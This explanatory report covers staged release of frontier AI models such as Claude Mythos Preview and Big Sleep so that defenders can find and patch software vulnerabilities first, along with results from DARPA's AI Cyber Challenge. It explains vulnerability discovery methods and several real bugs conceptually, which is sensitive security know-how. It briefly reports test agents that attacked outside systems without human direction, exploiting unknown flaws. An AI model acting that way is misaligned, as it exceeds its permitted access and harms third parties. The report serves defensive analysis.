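# Using Frontier AI Models to Find and Fix Critical Software Vulnerabilities Before Wider Release

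## The proposal and the terms it uses

Advanced AI models can find security flaws in software that experts have examined for years. This ability helps both people who repair software and people who break into it, so some AI developers release their models in stages. Organisations that build and maintain important software get the model first and fix the flaws they find with it. With luck, they finish the most urgent repairs before everyone else has the same capability.

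Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put this idea into practice on 7 April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic believed could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the total at about 50. Mythos Preview was thus a restricted model, one that its developer offers only to selected organisations. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, and the programme's page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, gives its purpose as a "head start" for defenders.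 A head start is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and its arrival in models that attackers can use.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" (Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*), though he thought the people panicking were right about the underlying problem. He also reported that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older public models, which would mean that defenders had already lost some of their head start when the project began.

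### The life of a bug

An invented bug illustrates the terms. A volunteer maintains a small open-source library for opening image files. A library is code that other programs include so that their authors do not have to write it themselves, and its maintainer decides what goes into the project. In 2014 a contributor added the line that calculates how much memory to reserve for a picture. It multiplies the width and height given at the start of the file, at one byte per pixel, and stores the result as a 32-bit number. Such a number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so larger results wrap around and start again from zero, like a car's odometer. A file that gives its size as 65,536 by 65,537 pixels therefore makes the library reserve 65,536 bytes when it needs about 4.3 billion. If the file then supplies 70,000 bytes of picture data, the library writes the last 4,464 over whatever is next in memory.

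That line is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone harm a software owner by making the software do something the owner did not intend. It is also a zero-day, because the library's maintainers do not know about it and no fix exists.

Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with many generated inputs to see which make it fail, can run for a long time without hitting this bug, because only an unusual pair of dimensions wraps round to a number smaller than the picture data in the file. One of the real examples Anthropic gave in April was similar. It was a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. A model that reads the code can pick out the multiplication directly, but at this point it has only found a candidate. Many candidates turn out to be harmless, and this one might be too if another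 part of the library already refuses enormous images.

To show that the flaw is real, the finder builds a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that demonstrates it. Here, an image file that crashes the program is enough. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. The attacker would have to choose those 4,464 stray bytes so that they overwrite, for example, an address the program later jumps to. People took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, according to Ablon and Bogart (2017), cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). A defender usually needs only the crash, not an exploit. Schneier thinks this difference currently gives defenders an advantage, which he expects to shrink as stronger models become public.

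Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the bug privately to the maintainer and waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. Anthropic follows this convention, and when a patch arrives early, it waits about 45 days from the patch so that users have time to update. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, explains that the convention assumes discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw during the waiting period. Independent discovery of the same flaw by a second party is called rediscovery. A flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years before one person found it may stay secret for another 90 days, but this is less clear when a model found the flaw in an afternoon and other people have similar models.

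Triage is the work of checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. The true positive rate is the share of checked reports that prove to be real vulnerabilities. If each report takes an evening to check, a volunteer with one free evening a week would spend one free evening in ten on false reports at a rate of 90%, and nine in ten at a rate of 10%.

The next step is the patch, which is easy to get wrong. A careless patch would reject any image wider than 65,535 pixels. The file from the report would no longer crash the program, and the library's tests would pass. But an image of 32,768 by 131,073 pixels would still get through, and the product of those dimensions also wraps round, to 32,768. The right patch checks for overflow before reserving any memory. Lbath and colleagues therefore require a correct patch to remove the cause without breaking the software.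 Stopping the original proof is necessary but not sufficient.

Finally the maintainer releases a new version and publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. The bug is now an N-day, meaning that it is public and fixed but still present on machines without the fix. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, notice the added check and work out what it guards against. The release therefore makes it easier to attack machines that don't yet have the fix, and installation can take a long time. Companies sometimes need more than six months to get a client-software fix onto 90% of machines, according to earlier work that Lbath and colleagues cite. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives an average of 491 days for critical security updates to hospital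 equipment.

### Why open-source components matter

The image library might be part of a messaging app, a viewer for medical scans and a bank's upload page, and the makers of these products may barely remember that they use it. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* calls open source the dominant form of software in enterprises, and IFP cites an estimate that 70% of commercially used code derives from open-source libraries. One flaw in a library can therefore expose many otherwise unrelated products. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives two well-known cases. The Heartbleed bug exposed sensitive data through OpenSSL, an encryption library that secured much of the internet's traffic, and a flaw in the logging tool Log4j set off a worldwide patching effort.

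Sharing a library also helps defenders, since one fix can in principle repair every product that includes it. But an attacker who exploits a flaw can make millions from a single ransomware attack, as IFP points out, while the benefit of fixing it is spread over countless users, each of whom counts on somebody else to do the work. That work often falls to a small team of volunteers. A programme that brings its own model and reviewers to such projects is trying to supply the missing help, though it also gives the volunteers more reports to handle.

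### Who proposed it before 2026

The general idea predates the models that made it urgent. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. They urged complementing such control with efforts to reduce the harm from any given level of spread.

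Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, framed this as a matter of timing (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). She argued that although the price of training the very best model keeps rising, the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Permanently restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would therefore require increasingly intrusive control for less and less effect. But the gap between the frontier and what everyone has still provides an "adaptation buffer" in which people know what is coming and can prepare. Toner wanted the buffer used for much more than scanning code, including training infrastructure operators, planning for recovery after an attack, and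 building new defensive tools on the best models. She acknowledged that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

In *Operation Patchlight*, the August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, Brundage asked the United States government to secure early access to each generation of frontier models for key open-source maintainers, free or at low cost, and to fund the work of using it. The proposed budget was $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for open-source security and $1 billion for tools that help critical infrastructure operators, often a single administrator, install patches and defend their systems. Brundage expected access alone to achieve little because many projects lack the people to use it.

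A month later Withers described almost exactly what Anthropic went on to do. Under "phased distribution", a particularly powerful tool would first be run on especially critical codebases, and developers would have time to fix what it found before the tool became widely available. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another research group, offered a more general scheme in the same year. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The restrictions increase with risk. Low-risk capabilities should spread as widely as possible ("Promote Access"), medium-risk ones should be distributed in a controlled way with priority for certain defenders ("Manage Access"), and the most dangerous ones should stay closed by default, with defenders given priority for any access that is allowed.

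The programme that began in 2026 was run by a company, without the public money that Brundage thought essential. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, chose to give access to a broader group of vetted defenders, with graduated safeguards. A Lawfare article by the IAPS report's writers argued that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defence at the organisations that need it most.

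### The argument in five premises

The case for the proposal rests on five claims:

1. AI models can find the flaws that matter, including serious ones in code that experts and fuzzers have already examined.
2. Maintainers and vendors fix the findings correctly.
3. Fixing them leaves attackers with markedly fewer flaws to find.
4. All this happens, installation included, before equal capability spreads.
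5. The process does not itself help attackers more than it protects users.

If all five hold, a developer has good reason to use its strongest model for defensive work before releasing it more widely. They don't have to hold equally for every system. A browser that updates itself may meet the fourth comfortably, while a hospital infusion pump misses it by a year.

The first three premises would justify scanning code with any model, public or restricted. The fourth justifies holding the model back in the meantime, which leaves defenders outside the chosen group without it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes most of the world as shut out of these capabilities, with the British AI Security Institute and, after talks, the EU among the exceptions.

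Premise 3, which is easy to overlook, depends on how many serious flaws the software contains and how many of them a search finds. If the image library contains three and defenders use a model to find and fix them all, attackers who later get the same model will find nothing. If it contains three hundred and each search turns up a different thirty, the defenders' fixes will barely reduce what attackers can find. The theory behind the optimistic case comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019). As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises it, an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws, so the defender wins when both sides invest heavily enough. But developers add code to real software every day, and with it new flaws.

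Withers also asks whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one would. If it does, a sweep with the best model also protects against attackers using any weaker model. Among human researchers, a less skilled one sometimes spots a flaw that a better one missed. If models vary in the same way, attackers with a different, weaker model could still find flaws that the sweep missed, and the head start would be worth less than the difference in capability suggests.

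The fifth premise is that the work itself can do harm. Every patch points to the flaw it repairs, attackers would have reason to steal a backlog of reports on unfixed flaws, and too many findings at once can overwhelm the maintainers who are supposed to act on them. The model is also a target. Withers notes that better offensive capabilities make a model more attractive to thieves, and that Anthropic has acknowledged that its systems are not yet hardened against a concerted effort by an advanced state.

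### Three meanings of "wider release"

Premise 4 sets a deadline, and the date depends on what "wider release" means. People use the phrase for at least three different events.

One form of wider release is general access with safeguards. Anybody can use the model, but it runs on the developer's computers, and filters try to detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic named this as its eventual aim for Mythos-class models, but acknowledged in its May update that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. As an intermediate step, on 6 October 2026 it opened a programme with three tiers of access, in which qualifying security professionals can use its most capable models with less blocking. The developer sets these terms and the release date, and can refuse a customer or close an account. Withers points out that if the model's weights stay private,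 the developer can also withdraw it entirely if misuse appears.

Publishing a model's weights is different because the publisher can't recall them or see how they are used. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. With an open-weight model, anyone can download these numbers and run the model on their own hardware, and their copies keep working even if the publisher later takes the page down. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues, in the context of weapons of mass destruction, that once a capable model runs locally, nobody can detect misuse or enforce guardrails. The same reasoning applies to software attacks. A developer that keeps its own weights private still cannot stop another company from publishing an equally good model. In September 2025, Withers put open-weight models only months behind the frontier, and Lbath and colleagues also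 report a lag of months in finding and proving vulnerabilities.

The remaining event that could end the head start is a rival developing an equivalent model, whether or not anyone can download it. Chatham House recounts that OpenAI gave its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited release shortly after Mythos. This release did little to end the head start because OpenAI also chose to restrict access. Other rivals might not, and a government could secretly keep such a model for its own hackers. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments are that China either already has comparable capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

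Anthropic can set the date of the first event but has at most indirect influence over the other two. Even its control over the first assumes that nobody steals the weights. For the defenders patching the image library, the deadline is whichever event comes earliest, and if that event is a secret foreign model, they may not learn that the deadline has passed.

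## How AI systems find and prove vulnerabilities

The first premise requires a model to notice serious flaws that experts and older tools have missed, and to show that those flaws are real. Older tools already flagged many possible flaws, but experts had to spend time checking them.

### What the older tools miss

A fuzzer only tests code that somebody has connected it to with a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's generated input to one part of the program. For the image library, one target might pass in random bytes as if they were a picture file. If nobody writes a target for the function that saves pictures, the fuzzer never tests that function, however long it runs.

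Since 2016 Google has offered open-source projects a free fuzzing service called OSS-Fuzz. By August 2023 it supported more than 1,000 projects and had led to fixes for over 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it reached only about 30% of a project's code on average, according to Google (2023). Maintainers had to write the fuzz targets by hand, which is a lot of work for volunteers.

Fuzzers can miss bugs even in code they reach, as the old FFmpeg flaw showed. They also do badly with text formats such as SQL, the language of database queries, because programs reject most random text before it reaches deeper code.

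Static analysis inspects code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns, such as a multiplication that sets how much memory to reserve. It needs no fuzz targets, but many of its warnings are false and it doesn't produce an input to prove the real ones, whereas a fuzzer reports an input that crashes the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, consider this a significant reason fuzzing became much more popular.

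### From fuzz targets to Big Sleep

Google first used language models to help its fuzzers. In a 2023 experiment, a tool picked out code that existing fuzz targets barely covered, and a program prompted a model to write a new target for it. The program then compiled and ran the result, and sent any compilation errors back to the model for another try. Coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, where coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that doing this by hand would have taken at least a day for tinyxml2 and several years for all of OSS-Fuzz's projects. Using one generated target, the fuzzer also found an already public flaw in OpenSSL, in code that no earlier target had covered.

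Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the generated targets had extended coverage in 272 projects and exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, although fuzzers had already spent hundreds of thousands of hours on those projects. One of the flaws had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, where human-written targets could not reach it. Another was in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format. A human-written target already covered the affected function but missed the bug, which the generated target found by exercising the function differently.

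By then models were also investigating the crashes, which are not always caused by bugs in the project. In one example, the generated target released memory too early, and the compression library Snappy crashed when it tried to read that memory. The model correctly identified the target as the cause. Google still wanted people to review these conclusions, and suspected that its unreviewed results contained more real vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported.

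In all this work, the fuzzer still did the searching. Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand described in June 2024, gave that job to the model. Naptime is a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its results. The model gets a code browser for looking up functions and where they are used, a Python interpreter for doing calculations and building awkward inputs, and a debugger for pausing the program to inspect its state. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed. Naptime also makes several independent attempts at each problem, because models proved inefficient at exploring several ideas within one attempt.

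Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In October 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team had chosen SQLite after a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found a less serious bug there. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, threw out the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. This method, called variant analysis, is easier than searching the whole program for any bug, because the agent starts with a concrete idea of what might be wrong.

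SQLite gives each column of a table a number, and uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function didn't allow for the −1. It used the number to calculate a position in a short array, got a negative result, and wrote to the memory before the array. The agent that found this bug first suspected a different function. It tried to run a test that came with the code change, but its copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed. It then looked for a built-in feature to use instead, wrote a query around it, and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. Its explanation had been vague, but became much more precise after the crash. Google Project Zero (2024) thought the full record read "a little bit like a human researcher".

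SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. Project Zero then tried to find it with a fuzzer and failed after 150 CPU-hours. But the fuzzer is poorly suited to SQL, and the team thought one built specifically for the target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep.

In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had helped stop an attack. Its threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify a flaw in SQLite. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it believed no AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt before. This is Google's account of its own tool, and human analysts supplied the lead, so the search was again narrower than a hunt through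 unfamiliar code. If the account is right, though, the model found a flaw that real attackers wanted to use, which a list of crashes can't show.

Big Sleep's public tracker listed 87 reports by the end of October 2026, 82 of them fixed, according to Lbath and colleagues. That is a modest total for two years, and Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview were much larger.

### How Anthropic ran Mythos Preview

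The scaffold behind those claims was simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes starting each run in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, that holds the program and its source code. Mythos Preview works there through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run software. Its instructions are essentially a request to find a security vulnerability.

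The model first rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. Runs start with the highest-rated files, and each focuses on a different file. This saves money and reduces duplicates, since hundreds of runs with the same starting point could keep finding the same bug.

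Within a run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it. With the image library, for example, it might write a file with suspicious dimensions and try to open it. It can also add debugging code or use a debugger, and it repeats the process as needed. At the end of the run, the model either states that it found no bug or reports a bug with a proof and the steps to reproduce it.

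Many of these proofs depend on AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector that Naptime also used. A program that writes a few bytes too far often keeps running normally. AddressSanitizer adds checks that stop the program and report an error when it accesses memory it shouldn't. The model has to produce an input that triggers the detector, not just a plausible explanation. In several hundred runs on FFmpeg, Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive. They had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real.

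Finally, a fresh copy of Mythos Preview receives each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This step removes bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody. Anthropic sends the most serious remaining bugs to expert human contractors before contacting the maintainers. In 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level of it.

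Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. The near-perfect record therefore doesn't apply to a flaw that shows one customer another customer's invoices. Such a flaw doesn't cause a crash, so confirming it requires knowing which invoices each customer is allowed to see. AddressSanitizer also doesn't show whether a memory error is useful to an attacker.

The FFmpeg flaw, like the SQLite one, involves a number with a special meaning. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice yet", but nothing stops a real slice from having that number. If one does, the decoder can mistake a neighbouring block that doesn't exist for a real one and write outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the mistake stayed hidden.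 Like the other best-known finds, it was old. It entered the code in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when a developer reorganised the surrounding code. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. That is a few hundred dollars per finding, not including the cost of checking them. The run that found the most serious vulnerability cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

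Outsiders could check little of this in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues spoke of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential ones. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some unpublished reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets anyone later confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw it describes is real. Stronger evidence came in May, when independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

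### A 27-year-old bug, step by step

The serious vulnerability found in OpenBSD, since patched, shows what reading code can add to random testing. It involves TCP, the protocol computers use to send each other data reliably. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added an option that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender knows that only 11 to 14 are missing.

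OpenBSD keeps a list of these missing stretches, or holes. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes any hole that the acknowledgement fills. If the acknowledgement reveals a new hole further along, OpenBSD adds it to the end of the list.

The code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. Second, if one acknowledgement deleted the only hole in the list and also required a new one, the system tried to attach the new hole to the deleted entry, and the machine crashed.

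It looked impossible for one range to both delete the hole and add a new one. To delete the hole, the range had to start at or before the beginning of the hole. To add a new one, it had to start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which comes later than the hole, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

But TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD determined which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3. An acknowledgement that starts at 8 is seven hours after 1, which is more than halfway round, so the system treats it as five hours before 1. It is also five hours after 3, so the system places 8 both before 1 and after 3. Genuine TCP numbers are always close enough together to avoid this problem, but OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker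 could send a number far enough away to cause it.

A reviewer looking at either mistake alone could reasonably have let it pass. The crash requires both mistakes and the wraparound, a combination that random traffic would rarely produce. A remote attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections, though Carlini and colleagues don't describe it as a way to take control of the machine.

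### The model, the scaffold and the benchmark

Restricting a model protects people less if a clever scaffold can get the same results from a public model. Glazunov and Brand ran the same models with and without the Naptime scaffold on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta made of small artificial programs. The table gives the models' scores on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, which require the model to make a program write past the end of a block of memory. The maximum score is 1.00, and scores for 20 tries count only the best one.

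| Model | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The Naptime scaffold greatly improved the results of the two stronger models but barely changed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Naptime requires a model to chain several tools together without a mistake, which smaller models couldn't do reliably. Prompt wording also affected the results. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

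Anthropic's tests instead varied the model, giving several models one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and grading the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 produced 150 to 175 crashes at the mildest grade and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview produced 595 across those two grades. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Because the scaffold was so simple, the model seems to account for most of what was new in April 2026.

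Aisle's reproduction of some of these findings with older public models doesn't contradict that, because anyone reproducing a published bug already knows there is one to find, and knowing that solves a large part of the problem.

Benchmarks give models a similar advantage. CyberGym, for example, consists of real vulnerabilities, but somebody has prepared each target, and Lbath and colleagues use its scores only as supporting evidence. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of the work on real code is finding where to look and working out what an attacker could control. A benchmark that counts solved targets also doesn't measure how many false reports a system would send to a maintainer. And if the vulnerabilities in a benchmark are already public, a model may remember them from its training data. Carlini and colleagues switched to searching for zero-days largely for this reason, and because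 Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on most of their existing tests.

Scores can also be too low or too high. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.05 on CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests because it had to answer immediately, with no room for reasoning. On another group of tests, its score of 0.76 with Naptime was too high because some of the programs had an easy way to crash that the designers hadn't intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

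### What the wider record shows

A broader test of premise 1 has to rely on results from real software. Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland collected such results in their November 2026 preprint. They used 53,057 sources, including academic papers, company reports, maintainers' accounts and incident reports, to build a timeline of 128 steps, each recording when a given kind of system first reached a given level. Direct evidence from real software supports 85 of the steps, and the rest come from benchmarks or inference.

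Their scale of autonomy, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, measures how much of the task a person still has to do. The dates below are for discovery.

| Level | What the system does | First shown on real software |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a person who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
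| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods | July 2026 |

A separate grade covers correctness. At C0 most results are wrong, and the level doesn't count. At C1 most are right, and at C2 they are right as often as an expert's, usually about nine times in ten. C3 requires the same precision in code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. The evidence is also graded. E1 is the developer's claim alone, E2 adds details others can check, and E3 means an independent party has confirmed the result.

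Models that wrote fuzz targets were at A2, and Big Sleep's first SQLite find was at A3. The June 2025 date for A4 is based on XBOW, a company whose agent submitted reports through HackerOne, which connects companies with outside bug hunters. The companies accepted 72% of 886 closed reports as genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. If the case is excluded for that reason, A4 would date from August 2025, when another agent reached expert precision on Android apps, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed.

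So agents were finding and proving real vulnerabilities without help, and with few false alarms, about eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview added C3, which Lbath and colleagues date to May 2026, when the independent confirmations appeared. Premise 1 requires this ability, and by early November Lbath and colleagues had direct evidence of it only for restricted models. Other systems had also reached C2 on less scrutinised code. In May, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to anyone. In October, 94.5% of the reports from an agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true.

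The A5 entry comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems without human direction, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in them.

These grades call for some caution because the preprint has not been peer reviewed and AI agents did most of the reading and scoring. Two of the researchers scored 16 of the most recent entries themselves and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for only 10. Agreement rose to 15 after the researchers spelled out their rules and the agents rescored everything, but by then the researchers were reviewing the agents' answers instead of scoring from scratch. The scoring agents were also Claude models, so Anthropic's products helped grade Anthropic's results. The independent confirmations make this less worrying for Mythos Preview's C3 than for entries that rely on a developer's own claims.

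The correctness grades measure how many reported flaws are real. Their largest gap is that they leave out the flaws a system misses, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains. An agent that files ten reports on the image library, nine of them correct, earns an expert grade even if it missed hundreds of other flaws.

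## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The contest used programs with known flaws planted in them, which made it possible to count the flaws that entrants missed. Entrants had to repair the flaws as well as find them, so the contest tests the first two premises together.

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, a similar contest that ended in 2016, automated systems attacked each other's programs and patched their own. The programs were simplified and made for the event, and the systems relied on methods such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down a given path. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, credits the earlier contest with pioneering cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without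 human help. The AI Cyber Challenge dropped the attacks, switched to real open-source software, and gave the entrants language models.

### The rules

A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company and one of the finalists. In the scored round of the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. They had no internet access except to approved language models and the files they needed to build software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

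Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Some of them were involved in the competition, as members of the winning team or as staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real C and Java projects. Trail of Bits wrote during the scored round that these were often old bugs put back into the code, but Zhang and colleagues describe most of them as new flaws, written by hand and only inspired by old ones, so that models couldn't know them from training. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project (a full scan) and six hours to search a recent change to the code (a delta scan). Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets, so the systems didn't have to write their own.

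A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Their value fell steadily with time, to half at the deadline. Suppose the organisers had planted the image library's overflow, and a system proved and patched it three hours into a full scan. It would earn 1.75 points for the proof and 5.25 for the patch. It could then submit a "bundle" stating that the proof and patch belonged together, which would add half their sum, or 3.5 points, if correct and subtract 3.5 if wrong. A patch counted only if it stopped every proof that any team had found for that flaw, as well as the organisers' own. Teams could also earn up to a point for judging whether a warning from a static analysis tool was real.

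Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's score for the whole challenge. The organisers multiplied the score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right nine times in ten lost almost nothing. One that was right half the time lost only 6%, though a volunteer maintainer would be less forgiving of that many errors.

### What the systems found and what it cost

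The table draws on programme manager Carney's award-ceremony slides (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*) and DARPA's later correction to the number of planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
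| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Many reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first announced that it had planted 70 flaws, which meant that teams had found 77% and patched 61%. News outlets such as CyberScoop published those figures. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), still contains two errors. It says teams patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified", but they patched 43 of the 54 they identified, or 80%, and 68% is the share of all planted flaws. It also refers to 63 challenges, when there were 63 flaws in 48 scored challenges.

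These totals pool the work of all seven systems. The winning system alone got credit for proving 43 distinct flaws, so the systems together found noticeably more than the best one did. Results improved after the semifinal partly because language models had improved, but the teams also had another year and $2 million each, and the organisers relaxed the rules. In the semifinal, the systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and could only submit patches for flaws they had proved themselves.

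The systems analysed 54 million lines of code in the final, and the teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of a warning, or a bundle, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. The $152 figure therefore seems to include many repeated proofs of the same flaws. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

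Dividing the total by the 72 planted and real flaws found gives about $5,000 per flaw. That could still be good value for a serious vulnerability, but it's far more than $152. The $5,000 figure also excludes the $14 million the finalists received to develop their systems.

Six of the 18 real flaws were in C code and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, although they patched many planted flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues give higher counts of 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Most of the flaws on their list look fairly mild. Of the 15 in Java, 14 made a program run out of memory or exhaust its stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls. Such flaws usually let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it. Only two of the ten C flaws were buffer overflows, the type in the invented image library.

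### Fuzzing and language models in the top three systems

All seven systems ran fuzzers on many processors at once. They differed in what they added to the fuzzers and how much of the work they left to language models.

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, tried to use every technique that worked. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug-finding modules that shared promising inputs. Some used advanced fuzzing techniques, such as steering the fuzzer towards a chosen part of the code. In others, language models wrote programs that generated test inputs, or picked out suspicious code and tried to build an input that would crash it. Eight different patching agents then worked on repairs, and Atlantis stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

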